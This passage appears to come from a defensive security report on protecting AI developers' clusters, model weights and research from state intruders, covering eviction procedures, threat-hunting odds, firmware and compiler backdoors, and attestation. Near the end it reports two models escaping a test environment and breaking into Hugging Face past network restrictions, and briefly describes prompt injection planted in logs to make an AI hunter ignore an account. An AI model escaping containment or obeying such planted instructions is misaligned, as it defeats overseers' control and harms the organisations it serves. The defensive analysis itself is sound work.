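A bandwidth limit does little to protect algorithmic insights. Even at the slowest speed, the 100 megabytes of source code in the table would take only about two hours to steal. To stretch that to 93 days, the company would have to limit the connection to 100 bits (about 12 characters) a second, which is too slow for almost anyone to work with the cluster.

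An intruder may not need to enter the cluster to steal research insights, since much of the research happens in the office. RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than those insights.

Sabotage requires a route into the cluster but no route out. Banerjee and Aarne divide it into two stages, in which attackers first break into the company's systems and then use that access to tamper with the model's development. An intruder can complete the first stage on the office network and leave altered code or data there for the company to import into the cluster. The intruder can also destroy the model if the imported code is able to delete the weights and their backups.

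Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming in a weight enclave and let code run there only after the company has tested and signed it. This should stop an intruder from running their own programs there. It helps much less if the programmers, reviewers or signing system use office computers that the intruder controls, because the company could then sign code that the intruder has altered, as SolarWinds did with its backdoored update.

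Training data is harder to check because there is so much of it and because harmful examples can look ordinary. Under the draft standard, a company would keep outside data in a physically separate area while software screened it, and people would review what the software flagged. Even the best available screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker, according to the standard. It recommends recording which version of the software checked each dataset so that the company can recheck the data with better tools later. The later check might reveal tampering after a model has been trained on the data, and fixing the problem could then require an expensive new training run.

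Few defenders have practised against both a network break-in and the attack on models that follows it. Banerjee and Aarne observe that specialists in breaking into networks usually know little about attacking models, while those who do may lack the skills of a state's hackers. They want the US government to pay for exercises that combine the two, using copies of the training systems for the attacks on models. A state would need both sets of skills too, which makes subtle sabotage harder than theft, though probably not too hard for the most capable intelligence services.

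### Which designs protect the weights from an office intruder?

Putting the cluster on a separate network does little if it still accepts office logins and laptops. The company has to make sure that nothing in the office can control the cluster. This requires a separate identity system for the cluster, separate computers for its administrators, and a private network for its management controllers. Monitoring data can leave the cluster as long as no commands can come back. Backups that contain the weights need the same protection as the cluster.

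An air gap gives more protection because an intruder in the office can no longer send live commands to the cluster. The company then has to control removable drives as carefully as it controlled its network. ESET recommends disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning each drive before it enters, and preventing programs from running directly from drives. A single import station can apply these controls for the whole cluster, but it becomes an obvious target and must not be controllable from the office network.

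Even a careful company may miss one of the many ways to control its cluster from the office network. A hardware limit on outgoing data still slows down an intruder who has found one, and it depends less than the other measures on the company detecting the intruder. Together with separate administration and strict control of drives, it could prevent an office foothold from leading to a practical theft of the weights, as long as nobody in the office can change the limit.

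Protecting the methods requires moving the research, including code, documents and discussions, onto a secure network. Thiergart and colleagues would do this by surrounding the weight enclaves with a larger air-gapped network for research. Researchers would lose easy internet access, and they could still carry ideas out in their heads.

Sabotage remains possible in all these designs because the company must bring in new code and data to train a new model. It can write and review the most important code on computers that never connect to the office network, but much of the data will still come from outside.

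## How hard is it to remove an entrenched intruder?

Removing an intruder who has been in a network for months usually takes weeks of covert preparation. The victim then disconnects from the internet for several days and replaces logins, keys and machines all at once. Victims who remove footholds one at a time often find that the intruder is still there. An AI developer's training machines may be easier to rebuild than most companies' servers, but the developer also loses more by stopping work.

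### Why removing footholds one at a time fails

An eviction fails if the defenders miss a single working foothold. If an intruder has ten footholds and the defenders have an 80 percent chance of finding each one, they have only about an 11 percent chance of finding all ten (0.8^10). Even with a 95 percent chance of finding each, they will miss at least one about 40 percent of the time.

The real odds are probably worse, because the intruder reacts. When an implant stops responding or a stolen password stops working, the intruder knows that somebody is looking and can use another foothold to add new ones. *Recovery and Aftermath* (Perry, O'Connor and colleagues), a chapter on security by Google engineers, gives the example of a company that knows of six compromised machines and rebuilds them. The intruder watches from a seventh as the six go offline, and may then destroy whatever is still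 within reach.

Most specialists advise waiting to remove an intruder until investigators understand the whole intrusion. The intruder can keep stealing in the meantime, so Perry and colleagues would act sooner against one who is already taking sensitive data or destroying systems. An AI developer that saw an intruder copying its model weights out of the network would have to cut the connection immediately, even if that warned the intruder.

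Removing every known foothold at the same time can also fail to keep an intruder out. Hewlett Packard did this, and the Cloud Hopper hackers still came back.

### A coordinated eviction, in order

The most detailed public instructions for removing an entrenched intruder are in CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021). CISA wrote them for federal agencies where Russian hackers had gone beyond the SolarWinds backdoor and worked inside the network.

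Investigators start by listing every system that trusts the same login service, because a stolen login might work on any of them. They then work out which machines each password stored or used on the compromised server could open. Unless they can show that all of this activity was innocent, CISA tells them to assume the intruder has the most powerful credentials on that server. They also look for forged logins, altered router settings and cloud applications with suspicious permissions.

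Responders need a way to communicate that the intruder can't monitor. Perry and colleagues suggest a new chat service on newly bought laptops, and paper notecards until the team knows whose computers are clean. An intruder in the old chat system would learn the date of the eviction, and might learn about weaknesses that only the investigators had noticed.

It is hard to prepare an eviction in complete secrecy, because CISA wants agencies to tighten their firewalls and limit connections between computers beforehand, and an attentive intruder could notice both. A company can reduce this risk by making the changes look like routine maintenance, or by saving the most obvious ones for the day of the eviction.

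The eviction itself follows a fixed order, which in slightly shortened form is:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet, so that implants cannot receive orders.
2. Change the password of KRBTGT, the account behind Windows login tickets, wait for the change to reach every domain controller, and change it again.
3. While waiting, delete the malware that investigators have already found.
4. After the second change, load clean software onto routers and other network devices.
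5. Remove any second login device, such as a registered phone, that nobody can account for.
6. Erase and reinstall the machines that the intruder altered.
7. Give administrators separate accounts and dedicated computers.
8. Replace all passwords and keys, including those of automated services and network devices.
9. Separate the office network from Microsoft's cloud, secure the cloud administrators' accounts, and then cancel all existing cloud tokens.
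10. Restart every server and workstation, and check that none of them missed a step.

The order of these steps matters because an intruder who still has access can obtain the new credentials too. If administrators changed their passwords before getting clean computers, an implant on an old laptop could record the new passwords as they typed. If the company cancelled its cloud tokens while the intruder still controlled an administrator's account, the intruder could issue new ones.

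An intruder who has administrators' credentials or has forged logins may control the identity system. In that case, CISA considers piecemeal repairs unlikely to work and calls for rebuilding all the systems that handle logins and trust. It says that rebuilding the entire environment is often the safest choice against hackers this capable.

The NSA's *Operating on a Compromised Network*, a 2014 guide for organisations that must keep working during repairs, is stricter about individual machines. For the most important ones, it recommends a new hard drive and a fresh copy of the firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer. It also recommends that staff reinstall these machines in a separate room, away from the live network, and never from backups, which may contain the intruder's changes. Perry and colleagues add that a company that discovers an intruder late may have overwritten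 its last clean backup. This is a particular danger with pre-positioned intruders, who may have arrived years earlier.

After reconnecting to the internet, defenders watch for the intruder's return. CISA allows another 60 days for tightening administrators' permissions and warns that these hackers show "extreme patience". Volt Typhoon stole the same victim's passwords twice in nine months, so two months without signs of the intruder would be weak evidence that a group like that had gone.

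In July 2025, CISA released a free *Eviction Strategies Tool* that made its advice easier to use (CISA, 2025). Defenders enter the techniques they have seen the intruder use, and the tool suggests actions from a database of more than 100 countermeasures. Jermaine Roebuck, a CISA official, said that organisations had struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order. The tool helps with both, but it works from what investigators have found, so it can't reveal a foothold they have missed.

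### The State Department's email system

The US State Department spent at least five months trying to remove hackers, widely believed to be Russian, from its unclassified email system. The hackers attacked in October 2014, and in November the department shut down its email worldwide to improve security, as PBS reported.

That month, specialists from the National Security Agency fought the hackers for about 24 hours. In Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017), Richard Ledgett, then the agency's deputy director, called it "hand-to-hand combat within a network". Whenever the defenders cut the link between the hackers and their malware, the hackers set up another. Ledgett did not name the department or Russia, but officials named both to the Washington Post, whose account appears in the Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*.

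The defenders had help that no company could expect. American spies were reporting on the hackers' preparations, and an allied agency had reportedly gained access to the security cameras at the hackers' workplace, according to Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017). Ledgett said the team eventually expelled the hackers.

But in February 2015 several sources told reporters that hackers still had access. The Register's *Hellooo, NSA?* (2015) describes staff deleting one piece of malware and then finding another variant. The intrusion had begun when someone using an out-of-date browser clicked a malicious link, and it had since spread to many of the department's computers overseas. Staff could not switch off the network because the department needed it running for security reasons. The November effort to remove the hackers may have cleared only part of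 the system, or they may have got back in.

On Friday 13 March the department took large parts of its email system offline again. Officials told ABC Radio that this was a final attempt to remove the malware (*State Dept. Shuts Down Email After Cyber Attack*, 2015). The department had "fully restored" email by the following Tuesday, according to *State Dept unclassified computer network back online* (Lee, 2015), but did not say whether the hackers had gone.

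### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, broke into at least nine American telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. American officials began investigating in late spring 2024. That December, they confirmed that the hackers still had access and that nobody yet knew the full extent of the intrusion (Axios, *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*, 2024). Later that month, AT&T and Verizon said their networks were secure.

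The FBI was more cautious. In May 2025 Brett Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, told Nextgov/FCW that the hackers were "largely contained", but that the bureau was waiting for the companies to say whether they had removed them completely. He said the companies were still looking for other ways in that the hackers might have created (*FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms*, 2025). He later called the hackers "dormant" and "locked into the location they're in" (CyberScoop, *Top FBI cyber official*).

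Containing an intruder is an achievement if it stops data theft. But the intruder remains in the network, and could become active again if an engineer changed the wrong setting or the intruder found a way around the barrier.

By February 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that all the companies had removed the Salt Typhoon hackers. AT&T and Verizon had both hired Mandiant, Google's security consultants, to check whether they had contained the intrusion. Senator Maria Cantwell asked for the results and accused both companies of stopping Mandiant from handing them over (Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026)). Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their weaknesses private, but without the reports outsiders have to rely on the companies' own statements. Michael Machtinger of the FBI said in 2026 that the group remained a broad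 threat to government and business, according to CyberScoop.

Telephone networks are especially difficult to clear of intruders. Many were built up as companies bought competitors and combined their systems, and the networks have to stay connected to one another. Even equipment with a known owner can be slow to remove. A congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite years of government restrictions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though traffic can cross a network without its owner helping the hackers.

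### Why Barracuda told customers to replace their machines

In 2023 the American company Barracuda concluded that some of its appliances, which scan incoming email for threats, were beyond repair. Suspected Chinese hackers had been using a previously unknown flaw in the appliances since at least October 2022. Barracuda discovered the flaw in May 2023 and sent a fix to every appliance within about a day.

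Barracuda's fix kept new intruders out but did not remove those already inside. Mandiant, which investigated for Barracuda, found that the hackers quickly changed their malware and added new ways to keep their access. On 6 June Barracuda told customers with compromised appliances to replace them immediately, even if they had installed every update. About 5 percent of the appliances in use showed signs of compromise.

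Replacing the appliance did not guarantee that the hackers were gone. At some of the victims they cared about most, they had installed a backdoor that hid in the appliance's saved settings, so a customer who copied those settings to a replacement could have infected it too. Mandiant concluded that the hackers had planned for the possibility of losing their access. A company moving to new machines therefore has to be as careful about what it copies to them as about the machines themselves.

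### What successful removals had in common

The best-documented successful removal is T-Mobile's, although its intruders had not had time to entrench themselves. Underhill (2026) reports in *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers* that after learning of the Salt Typhoon campaign, the company's security team searched for months before it noticed somebody running commands on its routers that seemed designed to map the network.

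The activity appeared to come from a router at a data centre in California, but the engineers found that router switched off. They removed it anyway and eventually traced the activity to another company's router in Chicago. The hackers had disguised the Chicago router as the California one so that a T-Mobile device near the company's headquarters would accept its connection. PhoneArena (2026) describes how Jeff Simon, then T-Mobile's chief security officer, drove to the site with colleagues and cut the cable with scissors.

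T-Mobile says the Salt Typhoon hackers never got past its network devices to customers' calls or messages. In 2024, people familiar with the case said T-Mobile knew where the hackers had entered and was highly confident that the route was closed, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024). T-Mobile published its own account in November 2026. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) found that the account had too little technical detail for outsiders to verify.

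Microsoft's cancellation of its stolen signing key in 2023 also worked, since the hackers then had to resort to phishing. In both cases the defenders knew which route the intruder was using and could close it in one step. They also had help from outside. T-Mobile was searching because it had heard about break-ins at other companies, and Microsoft learned of its intruders from the State Department. Machtinger said the telephone companies that contacted the FBI and CISA early limited the damage most successfully. The FBI has an interest in saying so, and better-run companies may simply have been quicker to call, but the claim fits the other cases.

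These examples are much less reassuring about an intruder who has spent years spreading through a network. At the State Department and the telephone companies, where the hackers had many footholds, defenders took far longer to remove them and could not publicly confirm that they had finished.

### What an eviction costs

CISA's plan for removing the SolarWinds hackers from a network requires disconnecting it from the internet for three to five days. In *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (CISA, 2021), a note for senior managers, the agency warned that a full eviction would be "costly, highly challenging, and complex". It gave federal agencies until mid-July 2021, about two months after it published the detailed instructions, or 90 days if they discovered the hackers' activity later.

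Victims rarely publish what they spent on removing an intruder, but Maersk's recovery from a 2017 attack gives some idea of the scale of a full rebuild. After destructive malware spread through its network, the shipping company reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It estimated its total losses at $250 million to $300 million, but much of that came from interrupted shipping, and Maersk did not have to find a hidden intruder first.

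CISA's one concession on downtime is that an agency may disconnect only the compromised accounts and machines with an internet connection, if it can reliably identify all of them. Few victims could be that sure if a skilled intruder was using legitimate tools already on their systems.

### What is different at an AI developer?

A developer's training cluster is easier to rebuild in some ways because its thousands of machines are nearly identical. Engineers can reinstall them automatically from one standard copy of the software instead of repairing each by hand. Perry and colleagues note that some computers can also check their own software cryptographically at startup, so a restart returns them to a known good state. Training programs regularly save their progress in files called checkpoints, so a developer can stop a run, rebuild the machines and continue with little lost work.

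The same uniformity is dangerous if the intruder has altered the standard copy or the server that distributes it, because the rebuild would then infect every machine. The developer has to clean both before rebuilding. Reinstalling also leaves firmware untouched, including the software on the chips used to manage servers remotely. Perry and colleagues say that a sophisticated attack may require replacing hardware, which is realistic for a few dozen email appliances but hardly for tens of thousands of scarce AI chips.

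Even a rebuild that works on 99.9 percent of a 10,000-machine cluster will leave ten machines with the old software. The machines in a training run communicate constantly, so one of those ten could give the intruder a way back into the rest. Rebuilding in batches has the same weakness unless the clean machines join a separate network that the old ones cannot reach.

Fast-changing systems mostly make an intruder harder to remove. Investigators need a complete list of accounts, applications and machines, but if the developer adds new ones every day, the list may be out of date before they cut off the intruder's access. They also need to know what administrators normally do, which is hard to establish when people's jobs and tools keep changing. Many credentials belong to automated programs, and replacing them all at once will break things that nobody expected to break. Freezing new accounts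 and software for a week or two would help, but it would also slow research.

This pace of change has advantages for defenders. Ordinary upgrades remove some footholds, and engineers who rebuild servers every week have more practice at it than those who have left the same ones running for ten years. An intruder may also be less likely to notice preparations for an eviction if machines are always going offline for other reasons.

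The biggest obstacle to removing an intruder is how much the developer loses by pausing its work. If it had 100,000 AI chips that would each cost $2 an hour to rent, leaving them idle for five days would waste $24 million (100,000 × $2 × 120 hours). It could lose more if customers cannot use its models, and managers might worry most about falling behind a competitor. Managers will be tempted to put off the eviction, clean only the machines known to be compromised, or reconnect before the cleanup is finished.

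A developer can design its network to avoid some of these losses. Training does not need the internet, so a cluster with its own logins and its own computers for administrators could keep running while the company removed the intruder from its office network, provided investigators had found no sign of the intruder in the cluster. A cluster that accepts office logins has to be cleaned at the same time as the office network. The systems that answer customers' questions are harder to disconnect, and the developer might have to build clean replacements before shutting down the old ones.

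The developer can also schedule the shutdown for a convenient time, such as the gap between two large training runs, and describe it as maintenance. The State Department called both of its shutdowns planned outages. Waiting for a gap gives an intruder more time to steal training methods, but it may be the only way to get managers to agree to stop everything at once.

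## Can an organisation show that no intruder is left?

An organisation cannot prove that its whole network is free of intruders. It can estimate the chance that one survived a search and prove narrower things, such as which software a server started on a particular day.

### Why a clean search is weak evidence

A threat hunt is a search for intruders who have not set off any alarm. The hunters look for malware, unusual logins and unexplained changes, but an intruder who is living off the land, using tools already on the network, produces few of these. The hunters may have to tell an administrator from an intruder when both use the same account and tools during normal working hours.

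Evidence also disappears. Many companies delete logs after 90 days, and some intruders delete them sooner. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security consultants in 2025, describes intruders wiping logs and disguising the dates on which they changed files. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026*, an article accompanying the report, that routers and similar devices have so little storage that investigators may find almost nothing on them.

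Sometimes the intruder controls the system that the hunters are searching. A program that lists a computer's files gets the list from the operating system, and an intruder who controls the operating system can remove files from that list. Hunters can instead switch the machine off and examine its disk from a clean computer, but switching it off erases any malware that exists only in memory.

Intruders can also work from the server that runs a virtual machine. Mandiant describes intruders copying virtual disks and extracting the Active Directory password database from the copies. They never log in to the virtual machine, so the security software inside it has nothing to detect.

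### What the detection statistics measure

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median dwell time, or time from intrusion to detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days, so in more than half of those cases, logs kept for 90 days would have missed the start of the intrusion. The BRICKSTORM hackers stayed for an average of about three times the espionage median.

The overall figure is low because many intruders are criminals who want money quickly, and some of them announce themselves. Victims' own staff found the first evidence in 52 percent of cases, an outside organisation told them in 34 percent, and the attacker told them in 14 percent. In ransomware cases, the attacker told them 44 percent of the time. A spy would avoid contacting the victim. If we leave out the cases in which the attacker did so, victims found about 60 percent of the rest themselves (52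 ÷ 86).

The share of its intruders that a company finds must be lower than 60 percent, because Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody discovered. The figures also mix careless criminals with skilled spies, and they come from organisations that hired Mandiant.

A third of victims learned of the intrusion from an outsider. Outsiders often notice an intruder because the same hackers or tools have turned up elsewhere, as happened when T-Mobile began searching for Salt Typhoon. If a state built new tools to use against a single AI developer, outsiders might never have a reason to warn that developer.

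### How much should a clean result change the estimate?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 30 percent chance of having an intruder, and that a hunt would find 60 percent of intruders and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 companies, 300 have an intruder. The hunt finds 180 and misses 120. It also finds nothing at the 700 companies without an intruder, so 820 companies get a clean result, and 120 of those still have an intruder.

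| Hunts that found nothing | Companies with a missed intruder | Companies with a clean result | Chance of an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 300 | – | 30% |
| One | 120 | 820 | 15% |
| Two, independent of each other | 48 | 748 | 6% |
| Two with the same blind spots | 120 | 820 | 15% |

If *p* is the chance before a hunt that an intruder is present, and *d* is the share of intruders that the hunt would find, then the chance that an intruder is present after the hunt finds nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

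A second hunt with the same logs and tools misses the same intruders, so it adds nothing. Most real second hunts fall between the last two rows. A new team may have better ideas about what to look for, but it can't read logs that the company has deleted.

Blind spots also limit what repeated hunts can achieve. If a fifth of intruders hide in places the available tools don't cover, every hunt will miss 60 of the 300. Even if the hunts find all the others, the chance that an intruder remains cannot fall below about 8 percent (60 ÷ 760). The company would then do better to spend money on examining a new kind of device than on repeating the search.

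The 60 percent detection rate is the hardest number to establish. A company can hire testers to plant harmless footholds and count how many its hunters find. If they find 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. The chance that an intruder remains after one clean hunt would then be between about 8 and 22 percent. Even this range assumes that the testers hide their footholds as well as a state's hackers would.

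### Implants below the operating system

Firmware sits on its own chip, so an implant there can survive a new operating system and a new hard drive. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, an implant that a group linked to Russian military intelligence had written into the firmware that starts a victim's computer. In 2015 another security company, Kaspersky, described a spying group that could rewrite the firmware inside hard drives from several major makers. Public cases are rare, possibly because such implants are hard to write for each model of machine, or because few defenders check.

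An older case shows how hard it can be to find altered hardware. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet spies put implants in 16 IBM electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The implants transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post nearby. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, concluded in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that the Americans would probably not have found the implants without a tip from another country's intelligence service.

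Even with the tip, about 25 NSA engineers had to work six days a week, using X-rays. At first they disagreed about whether the odd part they found was a Soviet implant or a memory circuit that IBM had added. The Defense Science Board estimated that fully testing a modern chip, with over two billion transistors, would take years. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips have about 208 billion transistors.

The board also warned that a patient intruder's implant can get into an organisation's "gold copy", the standard software it uses to restore machines, as staff update that copy over the years.

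### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

A company might try to avoid this problem by reading all its source code and building everything again. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed why that can fail. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack on the compiler:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
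2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the resulting compiler, and puts the original source code back.

Reading the source code of the compiler or the login program now reveals nothing wrong, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password to the login program and passes both changes on to every new compiler it builds. Thompson pointed out that the same trick would work in other programs that handle code, and even in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

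To catch this attack, which reproducible builds can miss, Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that brings in a second compiler from an unrelated maker. In the simplest case, the compiler under suspicion is one that its makers built with itself:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result contains different machine code from the suspect, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
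2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted, both files come from compilers that behave identically, so they should match exactly. Thompson's corrupted compiler would fail this comparison because the second compiler would not have inserted his changes. The second compiler can have other faults, even malicious ones, as long as it does not contain a matching attack.

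Wheeler tried this on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as the second one. The files did not match at first. After a long investigation, the cause turned out to be an innocent fault in GCC's build process, which copied some parts from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding them. Once Wheeler corrected this, the files matched exactly. The test also exposed a small compiler that somebody had deliberately corrupted. So a mismatch is a reason to investigate, and the investigation may be slow.

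A match proves only that one particular file corresponds to its source code, so the company still has to check that the source code is harmless. The company also has to repeat the test for every release, since an attacker could put malicious code into one version's source and remove it from the next, leaving only the compiled program corrupted.

An AI developer cannot run the test on software whose source code the supplier keeps secret, which includes much of the software for AI chips. The supplier could run it, or let an organisation that both sides trust do so. Wheeler thought the test could in principle also work on chips, but one chip passing would not show that the next chip from the same factory would pass.

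### What measured boot and remote attestation prove

Measured boot makes a record of the software that a computer runs as it starts. Each piece of start-up software calculates a checksum of the next piece before running it, and sends the checksum to a small security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines the checksum with the value it already holds and keeps only the result:

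new value = hash(old value, checksum of the next piece)

A hash is a calculation that nobody can practically run backwards. Software can add to the record but cannot set it to a chosen value, so malware that starts later cannot erase the trace of how it got there. The final value matches the expected one only if the same software started in the same order. Measured boot only records what starts, while a separate feature, secure boot, blocks start-up software that lacks an approved signature.

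Remote attestation lets another computer check the record. That computer sends a random number, and the security chip signs the number and the recorded values with a key that never leaves the chip. The other computer then verifies the signature, checks that the reply contains the number it just sent, so that an old reply can't be reused, and compares the values with an approved list.

This proves only that a chip holding that key has recorded those values since the machine last started. To conclude that a particular server started approved software, the company must also trust the security chip, its own records of which chip is in which server, and the first piece of start-up code, which no earlier code has measured.

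A server can pass the check while an intruder is using it. The intruder may have broken in after the server started, or logged in with a stolen administrator's account. The approved software may itself contain a backdoor, in which case the server will pass every time. On many systems, the check also leaves out the firmware on some components, such as network cards or the chips for managing servers remotely.

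Attestation suits a training cluster well because thousands of nearly identical servers should all report the same values, so an altered one will stand out. Some AI chips can also attest to their own firmware. But every software or firmware update changes the expected values, so the organisation has to keep the list of approved values current and protect it from intruders.

### Why officials assume a breach

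American security agencies advise designing networks as if an intruder were already inside, because no test can show that none is left. At a meeting in 2010, Debora Plunkett, who ran the part of the NSA that protects national security networks, said that the most sophisticated adversaries would "go unnoticed on our networks", according to Fox News. Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA, said at the same meeting that an outside inspection had found adversaries in every major computer system it covered. By then McConnell led the intelligence business of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which had a commercial interest in the problem.

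The Defense Science Board wrote in 2013 that no test would ever prove a system secure. The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) assumes that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred", and the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) also advises assuming that an adversary is already present. Under this approach, known as zero trust, a network checks every request for access, even from its own machines, so that an intruder who controls one machine can reach less of the rest.

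"Assume breach" is a rule for designing networks that the NSA offers to clean and compromised organisations alike, so it can't help an AI developer estimate whether its own chance of having an intruder is 5 percent or 50 percent. The NSA also acknowledges that defenders may tire of constantly assuming a breach.

The NSA's 2014 guide assumes that a network is still compromised after the best available clean-up "because of what is not known". It therefore advises replacing or repairing the most important machines, even those that nobody suspects. This gives the organisation a reason to trust those machines even if its hunters missed something.

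### Does AI-assisted hunting change the odds?

AI can make a hunt much more thorough, because a model can read every login record and follow up far more oddities than a human team has time for. If this raised the share of intruders a hunt finds from 60 to 90 percent, one clean hunt would reduce the earlier example's 30 percent chance of an intruder to about 4 percent, instead of 15.

But AI can't read records that nobody kept. If a fifth of intruders leave no trace in the available records and AI finds 90 percent of the others, the chance that an intruder remains falls only to about 11 percent. Two hunts by the same model on the same logs would probably share other blind spots. For many companies, keeping logs for longer and collecting them from neglected devices may help more than a better model.

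Intruders use AI too. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that China-linked hackers run AI on their victims' computing power, which reduces outside monitoring. Model makers may then be unable to watch these hackers the way Anthropic watched the criminal who was looking for an unreleased Claude. Mandiant also describes malware that used an AI tool on the victim's computer to search for access tokens. Such activity could be especially hard to spot at an AI developer, where legitimate agents run all day.

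The AI hunter can become a target because it needs to read logs from the whole company. An intruder could also write instructions into those logs for the model to ignore a particular account. Hidden instructions like these have already caused one AI vendor's testing system to expose its keys.

AI may help more with checking code. Wheeler considered it impractical for people to keep reviewing a large compiler's compiled code in depth, but AI models don't get tired of reading machine code. Coding agents could also write the second compiler that his test requires, since it can be slow and has to compile only one program. The company would need an existing compiler to build the new one, but an attack hidden in the existing compiler would be unlikely to recognise a program written later.

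A code audit that finds nothing still leaves some doubt. Programmers have held contests to write malicious code that looks innocent, and an AI model may also miss some of it. AI review should catch many more planted flaws than human review alone, but the same calculation applies to it as to a hunt for intruders.

### Which claims can an organisation support?

An organisation can make well-supported claims about named components on particular dates. A developer with a carefully run weight enclave might be able to say the following:

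| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 March, all 2,000 servers in the enclave started software on the approved list | Signed attestation reports from every server | A later break-in, a backdoor in approved software, or altered firmware that nothing measured |
| The compiler for the March release matches its source code | Wheeler's test on that exact file | A backdoor in the source code |
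| From January to March, only 14 named accounts logged in to the weight servers | Logs that each server sent at once to a separate system, which office administrators cannot change | An intruder using one of the 14 accounts, or a login that bypassed the logs |
| On 5 March, the company replaced the enclave's signing key on a newly installed server | Records of the work, and a test showing that the enclave rejects the old key | Theft of the new key |
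| In March, hunters found no sign of 40 listed techniques on the listed devices | The hunters' report, and their success rate with planted footholds | Other techniques, other devices or a missed foothold |

The claim about logins depends on complete logs. Mandiant advises companies to test whether important machines are sending the expected records, and to set an alarm for any log that stops unexpectedly, since an intruder may have switched it off.

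The dates of the searches matter because new intruders can get in afterwards. Suppose two independent hunts have reduced the chance that an intruder is present to 6 percent, and each month there is a 1 percent chance that a new one gets in and stays. After a year, the chance that an intruder is present has risen to about 17 percent.

Companies often announce after a search that they found "no evidence" of an intruder. Outsiders can judge such a statement only if the company discloses which systems it searched, how far back its logs went and how many footholds planted in tests its hunters usually find.

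## Should a lab clean its existing network or build a separate one?

A lab that cannot rule out an old intrusion should probably build a small separate network for its model weights and most sensitive research, and keep using its office network as if an intruder were still there. Cleaning the existing network is cheaper and quicker, but the lab could never be sure it had worked. A new network can start clean if the lab is careful about what it transfers from the old one.

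### Working on a network that may be compromised

The NSA's 2014 guide for organisations that have to keep using a compromised network contains 33 measures, 24 of which the agency rates highly important. About two-thirds are things any organisation should do all the time, such as installing updates and letting only approved programs run. The NSA intends the full set for a limited period, while staff replace or reinstall machines. It warns against overreacting, because some of the measures can make a network unusable.

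The most relevant measure for an AI developer is to take critical material, such as source code and documentation, off the network. The NSA strongly favours keeping this material on a physically separate network and would allow it back only after a thorough risk analysis. An organisation that keeps its old network may therefore still end up building a small new one.

Other measures limit what an intruder can do with a foothold. Ordinary computers should not connect directly to one another, because intruders use those connections to move between machines. Administrators' accounts should have no email or internet access and should work on only a few machines. Staff should disable every account that nobody can vouch for, including those of automated services. The NSA advises changing all passwords just after discovering the intrusion, and again once the other important measures are in place.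 When staff start replacing machines, they must include the administrators' own computers and should then move early to the servers that control logins.

The guide is written for an office of Windows computers and barely covers cloud logins, so a modern lab would have to adapt it. Dividing a network with software settings also works only while the intruder can't change or bypass them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports that the models got past network restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, and that security experts now think such tests may need an air gap. A state's hackers could use models at least as capable to attack the internal barriers of an office network.

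### The separate network in the SL5 draft

The most detailed public design for a separate network is the draft SL5 standard of March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a company whose AI is close to automating AI research. They reason that such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so their design includes no systems that the public can reach.

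The design has two layers. The outer one is an air-gapped research network, where staff write code, plan experiments and run less dangerous models. It can span several sites, including a city office. AI models can also write and run their own experiments on this network, in confined environments where unreviewed code has few privileges.

The research network contains the weight enclaves, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights to train, run or study the model. Each enclave has to fit in one building and runs only code the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. The AI chips would check the signatures themselves and block their host servers from accessing chip memory, so an intruder who controlled a server still could not read the weights on its chips.

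All of this equipment, including the researchers' own computers, has to be in shielded areas that allow no wireless devices, cameras or microphones and normally have no windows. Thiergart and colleagues would sort employees into five levels by what they can access, and vet those at higher levels more thoroughly and more often. Two people would have to approve any operation on the weights.

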